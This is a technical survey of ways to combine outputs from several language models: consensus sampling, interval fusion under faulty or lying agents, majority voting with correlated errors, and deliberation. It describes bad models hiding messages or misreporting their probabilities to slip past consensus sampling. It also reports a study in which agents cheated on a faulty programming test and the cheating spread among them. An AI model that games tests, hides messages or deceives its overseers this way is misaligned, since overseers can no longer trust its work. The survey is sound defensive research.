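Long texts are difficult to combine by voting because two honest models rarely write the same one. Inspecting outputs is also unreliable, because a program can contain a vulnerability, or an image a hidden message, that no practical test detects. Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, instead compares the probabilities that models assign to a text. If one model produces a text that the others were almost as likely to produce, the text is unlikely to be an attack by that model alone.

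The method takes n models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. It then repeats the following steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and let it write a text.
2. Compute the probability of exactly this text under each of the n models.
3. Return the text with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all n.

If no round returns a text, the method abstains.

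Suppose one of three models always writes the same harmful text, which each of the other two would write once in a million attempts, and s = 2. In a given round, the method picks the bad model about a third of the time. The two smallest probabilities of the text average one in a million, and all three average about a third, so the method accepts the text with a probability of about three in a million. The harmful text therefore gets through about once in a million rounds, which is about as often as a safe model would write it.

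In general, the chance that a round returns a given text is exactly the average of its s smallest probabilities, which is no larger than its average probability under any s safe models. Adding this up over the harmful texts and the R rounds gives the guarantee:

probability of a harmful output ≤ R × (average probability of a harmful output among the s safest models).

The bound holds for any definition of "harmful", even one that nobody has written down. The method also limits hidden messages. Once the safe models have written R texts, the other models can influence only which of those texts the method returns, or whether it abstains, so each output can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits from them. With R = 3, that is two bits per output, though leaks add up over many prompts.

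The risk bound holds for any s, but it is useful only if the safe models rarely produce harmful outputs. Suppose "harmful" means "false", s = 2, and two of three models share a misconception that they repeat half the time. The two safest models then include at least one of these, so their average risk is at least 1/4. Over R rounds, the bound is at least R/4, so it gives no guarantee for four or more rounds.

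The method also requires the models to report their probabilities accurately. A bad model that always writes the same harmful text but reports its probability as one in a million would get the text accepted every time the model is picked. The collector therefore has to run the models itself or check the probabilities some other way, which rules out many commercial models that it can reach only through a provider.

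How often the method abstains depends on the overlap Δ between the safe models, which is the sum over all texts of the smallest probability any safe model gives the text. Δ is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same text. If more than half of the models are safe, the method abstains with probability at most (1 − Δ/s)^R. For s = 2 and Δ = 0.2, this bound is 0.9^R, so 44 rounds bring it below 1%. However, the risk bound is then 44 times the risk of the safe models.

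A safe majority is necessary because s or more bad models could give every ordinary text a probability of zero. The s smallest probabilities would then all be zero, and the method would always abstain. Byzantine agreement needs more honest participants than a simple majority, n ≥ 3f + 1, because it has no trusted collector.

Abstention is unavoidable with this kind of guarantee because a text that only one model would write may be a brilliant answer or an attack, and the probabilities look the same in both cases. Kalai and colleagues cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted and that later turned out to contain a National Security Agency backdoor. They prove that no other method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

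In the main experiment on consensus sampling, two sources generated ordinary images with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same model to hide a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random returns an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and because the third source assigned a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to every other.

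Independently trained models overlap far less, especially on long texts, where small differences in style accumulate. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce abstention by keeping the rejected texts. In one version, when all rounds have failed, a coin toss decides whether to abstain or return one of them. However, the original risk bound does not cover a text that has failed the test. This version also picks the text with the highest total under the n − s models that rate it most probable, so a single bad model can get its own text picked by giving it a probability of 1.

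Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap instead, for example by having large models write short hints from which one small, trusted model produces the final text. This is unnecessary for short answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that both answer yes 90% of the time overlap completely, and the method abstains only because of the other models.

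## Combining intervals for an unknown quantity

For the approval-based consensus interval, the agents' reports are opinions about what is acceptable. When the question has a true answer, the combined interval should contain that answer and be narrow enough to be useful.

The union of the reports contains the true value if even one agent is right, but it is wide, and any agent can enlarge it without limit. For the five agents, it consists of [10, 24] and [40, 50]. The intersection is narrow, but one wrong interval is enough to make it miss the true value. For the five agents it is empty, because the fifth agent's interval has no point in common with the others. In a large panel, honest mistakes alone can make the intersection unreliable. If each of n intervals misses the true value with probability α, the intersection can miss it with probability as high as nα. For ten agents and α = 10%,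 this bound is 1, so the intersection carries no guarantee.

A compromise is to keep the points that lie in at least k of the n intervals. The choice of k depends on whether we assume a limit on how many intervals are wrong or on how often each one is wrong.

### Limiting the number of wrong intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) presents a method for control programs, such as one that runs a chemical reactor, to survive the failure of a sensor such as a thermometer. Each sensor reports an interval, and at most f of the n intervals are faulty. The true value lies in every correct interval, so it lies in at least n − f of the n intervals. Marzullo's method returns everything between the smallest and largest points that lie in at least n − f intervals. As with net agreement, one pass over the sorted endpoints is enough to find these points. In *Formal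 Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a proof-checking program to confirm that the result contains the true value if no more than f intervals are faulty.

For the five reports, f = 1 gives [14, 20] and f = 2 gives [13, 21]. With f = 0 no point qualifies, so at least one agent is wrong. As long as at most f agents are wrong, any report that does not overlap the result must be faulty, so both f = 1 and f = 2 show that the fifth agent is faulty. But if the true value is 45, four agents are wrong, which exceeds both limits, and neither interval contains the true value.

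The result can include values that cannot be correct. Suppose three agents report [0, 4], [3, 10] and [9, 12], and f = 1. The first two intervals overlap from 3 to 4 and the last two from 9 to 10, so the method returns [3, 10], although only one interval contains the values between 4 and 9. Marzullo fills the gap so that the control program always receives a single interval.

How wide the result can be depends on f. Each end of the result lies in at least n − f intervals. Two groups of n − f intervals, chosen from n, share at least n − 2f members, and every shared interval contains both ends. At least n − 2f of the reports are therefore as wide as the result or wider. This leads to three cases:

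- If f is below n/3, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of these wide reports is correct. The result is no wider than some correct interval.
- If f is below n/2, the result is no wider than some report, but that report may be faulty.
- If f is n/2 or more, there is no limit. With five agents and f = 3, a point needs only two intervals, so two liars who both report [1000, 1001] stretch the result to 1001.

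The first two cases differ because Marzullo also counts an interval as faulty if it contains the true value but is too wide. Suppose the true value is 10, two honest agents report [8, 10] and [10, 12], and a liar reports [0, 100]. With f = 1, the result is [8, 12], twice as wide as either honest report. When f is below n/2, the result is at most twice as wide as the widest correct interval, because each end of the result lies in at least one correct interval and all correct intervals contain the true value.

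A small change in one report can also make the result jump. With f = 1, the reports [0, 10], [6, 16], [8, 12] and [12.1, 20] give the result [8, 10], which three intervals cover. If the fourth agent lowers its interval by 0.1, the point 12 also lies in three intervals, and the result doubles in width to [8, 12]. Rushby recommends an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that avoids such jumps. It runs from the (f + 1)th largest lower end to the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, which is [8, 12] both before and after the change. This interval always contains Marzullo's, so it is just as safe, though sometimes wider. For the five agents, it is [14, 21] with f = 1 and [13, 22] with f = 2, where its ends are the median lower end and the median upper end.

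In the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published by Richard Brooks and Sitharama Iyengar in 1996, each agent reports a single best estimate as well as Marzullo's interval. The algorithm is meant for networks in which every agent collects the reports for itself and a faulty agent may send different reports to different agents. Each agent divides the line into stretches according to how many intervals cover them and drops those covered by fewer than n − f intervals. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining stretches, weighting each by its number of intervals. For the five reports with f = 2, the remaining stretches are 13 to 14, 14 to 20 and 20 to 21, covered by three, four and three intervals, and the estimate is 17.

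According to *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar, 2022), the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm has a smaller worst-case gap between agents' estimates than Marzullo's, though its gap can be larger in particular cases. Suppose f = 1 and the fifth agent sends [40, 50] to one agent and [18, 30] to another. The midpoints of their Marzullo intervals are 17 and 17.5, while the Brooks–Iyengar estimates are 17 and about 18.5. Temprana Alonso and colleagues also prove that accuracy and agreement conflict in general. In the extreme case, agents designed only to agree can ignore their sensors and all output the same constant.

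### Limiting the probability of a miss

A firm limit on the number of wrong intervals is often hard to justify for language models. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) instead assumes that each interval misses the true value with probability at most α. Its majority-vote set contains every point that lies in more than half of the intervals. For the five agents, this set is [13, 21], the same as Marzullo's result for f = 2. If the qualifying points form separate stretches, the set leaves out the gaps between them.

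The set misses the true value with probability at most 2α, however the agents' errors depend on one another. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let φᵢ be 1 if interval i misses the true value and 0 otherwise. The set misses exactly when at least half of the intervals do, that is, when the average of the φᵢ is at least 1/2.
2. The expected value of each φᵢ is at most α. Expected values add up whether or not the errors are independent, so the expected average is also at most α.
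3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level t with probability at most its expected value divided by t. With t = 1/2,

P(the set misses) ≤ α / (1/2) = 2α.

When n is odd, at least (n + 1)/2 intervals must miss for the combined set to miss, so the bound improves to 2αn/(n + 1). For five agents with α = 10%, the bound is 16.7%.

Some patterns of error reach this bound exactly. Suppose that all five agents are right in five-sixths of cases, and that three agents, chosen at random, are wrong in the remaining sixth. Each agent is wrong with probability 1/6 × 3/5 = 10%, as stated, but the majority is wrong in a sixth of all cases. The majority is wrong most often when errors occur in groups of exactly three, because fewer would not form a majority and more are not needed. If all five agents always gave the same interval, the set would miss only 10% of the time.

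If the agents' errors are independent, the combined result is far less likely to miss the true value than any single agent. For n agents that each miss with probability α, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a combined miss by exp(−2n(1/2 − α)²), which falls exponentially as n grows. With 25 agents and α = 10%, the bound is 0.03%, and the exact probability is about one in six million. If the errors can be dependent, the probability can be as high as 19.2%.

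The agents' errors on the question at hand must be independent, not just their random choices. If a tenth of all questions mislead every agent and the rest mislead none, each agent's interval misses the true value 10% of the time, and a majority of the intervals miss it just as often, however many agents there are.

The threshold can be a share other than one half. Gasparin and Ramdas show that the set of points in more than a share τ of the intervals misses the true value with probability at most α/(1 − τ). The union has τ = 0 and the intersection has τ = 1 − 1/n, so their bounds are α and nα. The table applies every threshold to the five reports, with α = 10%. Its second column gives the largest number of intervals that can be wrong while the combined set is still certain to contain the true value.

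| Intervals that must contain a point | Wrong intervals tolerated | Result | Miss probability, any dependence | Miss probability, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | [10, 24] and [40, 50] | at most 10% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 3 | [12, 22] | at most 12.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 2 | [13, 21] | at most 16.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1 | [14, 20] | at most 25% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0 | empty | at most 50% | 41% |

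If the errors are independent, a collector can use [14, 20] for 90% coverage. Under arbitrary dependence, only the union is certain to reach 90%.

A threshold of τ = 1/2 is a natural choice because it is the lowest that guarantees a set no wider than the widest interval. For any τ, every point in the set lies in more than nτ intervals, so the widths of the intervals add up to at least nτ times the width of the set. The set is therefore never wider than the average width divided by τ, which is twice the average for a majority vote. The majority-vote set can still be wider than a typical interval. For three nested intervals with widths 10, 8 and 3, it has width 8, while picking one of the intervals at random gives an average width of 7 and misses the true value with probability at most α.

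If all the intervals have the same width and n is odd, the collector can simply take the median of the midpoints and put an interval of the common width around it. This interval contains the majority-vote set, so it also misses with probability at most 2α. If the fourth agent widened [13, 21] to [12, 22], the five midpoints would be 15, 17, 19, 17 and 45, and the median, 17, would give [12, 22].

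Gasparin and Ramdas also give a way to shrink the set without weakening the 2α bound. The collector puts the intervals in random order and keeps only the points that, after each interval is added, lie in a majority of the intervals so far. With the five reports in the order in which they first appeared, this gives [13, 20] instead of [13, 21]. The method is risky when the panel includes an outlier. A majority of two intervals is both of them, so the set is empty if the fifth agent, the outlier, comes first or second, which happens in 40% of orders.

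The majority-vote set misses the true value whenever it is empty, so it is empty with probability at most 2α. If a panel with stated 95% intervals produces empty sets on a quarter of a long list of questions, at least some of the agents' intervals do not have their stated coverage.

### How liars weaken the bound

Gasparin and Ramdas allow each interval to have its own miss probability and replace α in the bound with the average of these probabilities. A liar's interval may miss every time, so with f liars among n agents the bound becomes 2(f/n + (1 − f/n)α). With 100 agents, 10 of them liars, and α = 10%, the bound is 38%.

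Applying Markov's inequality to the honest agents alone gives a better bound, which their paper does not state. In the worst case, all f liars miss. The set then fails only if at least n/2 − f of the honest agents miss too. The expected number of honest misses is at most (n − f)α, so for f < n/2

P(the set misses) ≤ (n − f)α / (n/2 − f) = 2α(n − f)/(n − 2f).

In the example, this bound is 22.5%. It rises to 35% with 30 liars and 60% with 40, and at 50 the liars can exclude the true value on their own. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the honest agents' errors may again come in groups just large enough to change the result of the vote.

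This bound is for a fixed-set adversary. A flexible-set adversary, which sees the intervals before choosing its f agents, can add f misses to those that would occur anyway. The numerator is then nα instead of (n − f)α, and with 10 liars the bound is 25%.

The combined set is again much less likely to miss the true value if honest agents err independently. With 10 fixed liars, at least 40 of the 90 honest intervals would have to miss it, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is below one in a billion. If fewer than half of the agents are liars, they also cannot add points to the set that lie outside every honest interval.

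### Do models' intervals have their stated coverage?

All the bounds that use α require each agent's true miss probability, which language models usually understate.

Qin and Andriushchenko let language models search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before forecasting numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. Even with this help, coverage of the 90% intervals fell as low as 61.5%, for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so current models may be closer to 90%.

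Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% for answers above 100,000, so a single α doesn't describe a model well. GPT-5.4's coverage also fell from 75.3% to 68.2% when the prompt did not name a confidence level. Longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount of reasoning.

Suppose a collector takes a majority vote of the three best models in this test, whose intervals missed the true value 20.9%, 23.6% and 24.7% of the time. If each model's intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, the vote would miss at most 15% of the time. With the measured rates, that bound rises to 34.6%. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would miss 13.5% of the time, less often than the best model alone. The vote's actual miss rate depends on how often the models miss the same questions.

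The models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* answered 400 questions about personality traits, health and the job market. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. Coverage may have been this low because many of the true values were statistics for narrow groups that no published source states directly. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not improve coverage.

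At these rates the 2α bound exceeds 100%. When each interval is more likely to miss than not, adding agents with independent errors would make a wrong majority more likely. The models also erred in a common direction. On questions about a US health survey, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. If the agents all guess low, their intervals can overlap well and still all lie below the true value.

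Epstein and colleagues tested whether models widen their intervals enough when asked for more certainty, though the models they used are now old. On the 500 puzzles in their test set, FermiEval, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%. Intervals that the researchers built from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the same levels.

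To explain this, they propose that a model acts as if it sees only a random slice of its own range of possible answers, a "perception tunnel". In that case, a majority vote among runs of one model would not help. Suppose each slice holds 65% of the model's full distribution. A 90% interval within a slice then covers 0.9 × 65% = 58.5% of the distribution. The majority-vote set of many runs covers the same share, because it keeps the middle of their intervals.

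Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their hypothesis, a different rule recovers the full 90%. It takes the 5th percentile of the runs' lower ends and the 95th percentile of their upper ends. This rule is less robust, because anyone who controls more than 5% of the reports can move either end as far as they like. The resulting interval also reflects only the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. A collector with labelled cases can instead measure how often the intervals miss and widen them accordingly.

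### Single scores

Agents often report one number with no interval. The median of their estimates then has a guarantee like that of the majority-vote set. Gasparin and Ramdas show that if each estimate is within a distance w of the truth with probability at least 1 − α, the median is within w of the truth with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The midpoints of the five reports, 15, 17, 19, 17 and 45, show how the common rules differ. The mean is 22.6, which is above all but one of the midpoints. The median is 17, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 17.7. If the fifth agent reports an even higher number, only the mean changes. If a second agent changes its 15 to 45, the median moves only to 19, but the trimmed mean jumps to 27 because it drops only one of the two outliers. Using a trimmed mean therefore requires a good guess at the number of bad reports. When errors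 are independent and normally distributed, however, the mean is more precise than the median, and a large panel that uses the median needs about 57% more agents to match it.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared these rules for panels of language models that grade other models' answers. Such panels usually report the mean score, which faulty judges can skew, for instance by giving everything top marks. Sometimes the program that reads a judge's output cannot find a score and records zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest judge was 33%.

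Judges often score several attributes, such as correctness and clarity. Taking the median of each attribute separately ignores how each judge's scores relate to each other. Suppose the right scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a faulty judge gives 0 and 5. Each score is possible by itself, but the pair is far from the other judges' scores. RoPoLL uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score vectors. A program finds it by starting at the mean, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current point, taking the weighted mean, and repeating until the point stops moving.

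The geometric median also has a simple guarantee. If all but a share a of the judges are within a distance r of the truth, and a is below one half, the result is within

r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a).

With 30% bad judges, this bound is 1.11r, but it grows without limit as the fraction a of bad judges approaches one half. For a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is within r of the true score as long as most judges are.

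Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open-weight judges on three benchmarks, replacing up to 50% of the scores with faulty ones. When the faulty scores were random extremes on each attribute, the geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the mean. When they came from a distribution with very large outliers, it was ten to a thousand times more accurate. The 19% figure is more relevant to practical use, because the huge outliers lay outside the scoring scale and a simple range check would have caught them. On a scale from 0 to 5, replacing 30% of the scores with faulty ones can move the mean by at most 1.5 points. With ordinary noise around the right score, the mean was the best rule.

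Adding judges improves precision less than it would if their errors were independent, because the errors had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean of three judges is as precise as that of 1.5 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is more precise than two independent judges. Acharya and colleagues therefore favour panels of three. But the median of three scores is unreliable if two of them are bad. If each score has a 30% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, this happens 22% of the time. With five judges, the median is unreliable if three scores are bad, which still happens 16% of the time.

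## Majority voting and errors that agents share

When a question has only two possible answers, the usual way to combine reports is to count votes, because methods that overlap intervals or sort their midpoints don't apply. The best-known guarantee for a majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It is much stronger than the 2α bound for intervals, but it requires the agents' errors to be independent, whereas the 2α bound holds however the errors depend on one another.

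### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's premises:

- Dichotomy: there are exactly two options, one of them correct.
- Completeness: every agent votes for exactly one option.
- Homogeneity: every agent votes correctly with the same probability p.
- Reliability: p is above one half.
- Independence: one agent's error makes no other agent's error more or less likely.

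The number of correct votes then follows a binomial distribution, and the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. For odd n, this probability rises with the size of the panel and approaches 1. If p = 0.7, a single agent is right 70% of the time, three agents 78% and 25 agents 98%. If p is below one half, the effect reverses. With p = 0.4, a majority of 25 agents is right only 15% of the time.

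The theorem fails without independence, but some of its other premises can be relaxed. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) cites a proof that the theorem holds when agents differ in accuracy, as long as their average accuracy is above one half, and another that extends it to more than two options.

Under the same premises, the binomial distribution gives the odds that the majority is right as (p/(1 − p)) to the power of the vote's margin, whatever the size of the panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 agents with p = 0.7, whose majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A 13 to 12 vote among 25 such agents is no more reliable than one agent. But disagreement alone is not a sign of failure. With 20 independent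 agents that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two agents dissent in 61% of votes.

### How many liars a majority tolerates

Suppose that five of the 25 agents are liars who all back the wrong answer. The correct answer still needs 13 votes, and all of them must now come from the 20 honest agents. The probability of a correct majority falls from 98% to 77%. (If the five liars join 25 honest agents instead of replacing some of them, it is 81%.)

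In a large panel, the share of honest agents that vote correctly settles near p, so correct votes make up about (1 − f/n)p of the total. This is above one half when

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit is about 29% for p = 0.7, 44% for p = 0.9 and 9% for p = 0.55, so a panel of weak agents has little protection against liars even though Condorcet's theorem applies to it. Below the limit, adding agents helps, but slowly if the share of liars is close to the limit. With 20% liars and p = 0.7, the majority is right 77% of the time for 25 agents and 91% for 100. Above the limit, a larger panel with the same share of liars is more likely to be wrong.

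This limit assumes a fixed-set adversary. A flexible-set adversary takes over only agents that were about to vote correctly, so the limit against it is p − 1/2, or 20% for p = 0.7. With five such takeovers among 25 agents, the majority is right 51% of the time.

### The effective number of agents

The usual way to describe dependence is to ask how many independent agents a panel is worth. Give each agent a 1 if it errs and a 0 if it does not, and let σ² be the variance of this number. If every pair of agents has error correlation ρ, the share of agents that err has variance

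σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent agents, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ = 0.6, three agents are equivalent to 1.36 independent ones, and 25 are equivalent to 1.62. As the number of agents n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel is equivalent to more than about 1.7 independent agents.

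This formula describes the variance of an average, which is what matters when a collector averages scores. It does not determine how often a vote is right. Consider two large panels whose agents are each right 70% of the time:

- In panel A, each agent has a 60% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and is always right on the rest.
- In panel B, each agent has an 80% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest.

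On any one question, the agents err independently. In both panels ρ is 1/7, so the effective number of agents is at most seven. Seven independent agents with p = 0.7 would produce a correct majority 87% of the time. But the majority in panel A is almost always right if the panel is large enough, because agents are more likely to be right than wrong on every question. The majority in panel B is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and adding agents makes those errors more certain.

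*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule in terms of p(S), the agents' accuracy given the causes S that affect them all, such as the topic or a misleading source. As the panel grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Correlation that never pushes p(S) below one half only slows this convergence.

This harmless kind of correlation is possible only when ρ is small enough. If p(S) always lies between 1/2 and 1 and averages p, its variance is at most (p − 1/2)(1 − p). Dividing by p(1 − p), the variance of one agent's error, bounds ρ by 1 − 1/(2p), which equals the liar tolerance. For p = 0.7, any ρ above 29% therefore means that on some questions a majority of such agents is usually wrong, whatever the size of the panel.

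### How strongly models' errors correlate

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors reached 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two other datasets, the simulated panel's lead over the real one was smaller (14 and 8 percentage points), but the best single judge beat the real panel.

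Even a unanimous vote was weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, so the models may have agreed on a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

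Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the average correlation to 0.46. These models are no longer the newest, but stronger ones may do no better, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reported that more accurate models tend to share errors even when their developers and architectures differ.

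Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. They assume that each model votes according to a hidden score, part of which all the models share, and that the scores are normally distributed. The hidden scores of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. The median correlation between repeated runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than one run.

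Under this assumption, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √r ),

where r is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.7 and r = 0.6, this is 25%. However many such agents vote, the majority is right at most 75% of the time, compared with 98% for 25 independent agents. The correlation between hidden scores is larger than the correlation between errors, so we can't put r into the formula for the effective number. For these agents, r = 0.6 corresponds to ρ of about 0.39, the same as Kohli's average.

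Some published correlations are between models' votes rather than their errors. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages involve cryptography. Their yes votes varied about three times as much as independent votes would, which suggests that the five were worth 1.6 independent models. But five perfect models would agree every time, so a calculation based on votes would count them as one model.

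### Voting compared with deliberation

Prediction markets pay out according to what happens, so someone has to decide what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on this task, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, using 1,189 questions whose outcomes were already known. All three models received the same search results.

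| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best model by 1.01 points, or 12 questions. Three independent agents, each 82% accurate, would have reached about 91%. The models' error correlations ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, above 0.39, the value of 1 − 1/(2p) for p = 0.82. A much larger panel of similar models would therefore still get some questions wrong as a group.

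The vote counts also show that the errors are dependent. If they were independent, a unanimous vote would be right 99% of the time and a 2-to-1 vote 82% of the time. The actual figures were 88% and 58%.

The data do not support Kota's explanation that deliberation did poorly because confident models persuaded others to change correct answers. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, whereas the final vote got about 80 more questions wrong than the independent majority. Most of the difference existed before any discussion. When all three models agreed in the first round of deliberation, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous votes in the independent runs. This may be because the deliberation runs used different prompts.

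*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of discussion from that of extra time to think. Three copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers over three rounds, either reading one another's responses or each rereading only its own. For three different models, discussion improved accuracy by about one percentage point or less over a vote on the initial answers. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after discussion than after private reflection. Over longer discussions, the effective number of agents fell to nearly one.

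Many agents that changed their answers did so before reasoning about the other responses. Batra and colleagues tested this by making the agents answer as soon as they received those responses. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer, this early answer already matched the final one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% in private reflection. The reasons the agents then wrote often only justified a choice they had already made.

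*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compared discussion with private reflection, using five GPT-4o agents on questions they disagreed about. Reading the others' full reasoning made individual agents more accurate but did not improve the majority vote, and it used 57% more text.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why nearly all the benefit comes from the vote rather than the discussion. In its model, each agent revises its belief according to the answers it happens to see, and its belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that the expected value after a round equals the value before it. Discussion can therefore raise or lower an individual agent's belief in the correct answer, but it does not help on average. This result depends on how the model describes revision and does not hold if agents recognise good arguments more easily than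 bad ones.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, study that case. Suppose nearly all agents are wrong and a few are right. In each round, an agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its dissent with probability c and repeats the majority answer. It then comes to believe that answer with probability a. If it speaks up instead, agents reconsider, and let γ be the net rate at which they move toward the correct answer. The correct minority changes in size by a factor of

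1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

per round, so it grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, agents must withhold dissent less than 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on a task where each agent holds different clues and the group can find the answer only by sharing them. Groups whose c was further above their threshold gained less from discussion. Instructions to value cohesion increased c. Reasoning models withheld dissent less often but adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above the threshold under all instructions. Evidence that c causes the difference is mixed. Forcing agents to always repeat the majority answer removed nearly all the gain, but forcing them to always speak up helped only one of four models.

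Discussion is most promising when agents have different information, because voting does not combine that information. Kota's models all had the same search results, so they had little new information to exchange.

### Errors that spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents that behave well alone may behave badly in a group. Its 17 preregistered experiments used about 20,000 agents built from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

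In one team experiment, 4% of the agents cheated when their teammates' earlier work was all honest, and 94% did when it included a cheat marked "accepted". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A teammate's cheat also shows how to pass the test, so the agents may have been copying a method as well as following a norm. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

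Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. No work carried an "accepted" label. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

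Such contagion violates independence, because one agent's bad answer makes another's more likely. It also means that ρ is not a fixed property of the models. A collector that measured the agents' errors while they worked alone would have found hardly any cheating and could not have predicted how they would behave together.

The limit on liars fails too, because it assumes that honest agents stay honest. If one of 25 agents with p = 0.7 lies, the majority is right 97% of the time. If seven others copy the lie before the vote, the probability falls to 39%. An attacker that controls one agent may therefore influence many, and f must include all of them. Removing the first liar afterwards does not help if the others have already seen its answer.

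Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, let six agents exchange answers to factual questions for five rounds and estimated a reproduction number for false claims, like the one used for diseases. It was 1.08, slightly above the threshold of 1 at which false claims sustain themselves. Checking claims against outside sources, giving unreliable agents less influence and isolating the worst ones reduced it to 0.81.

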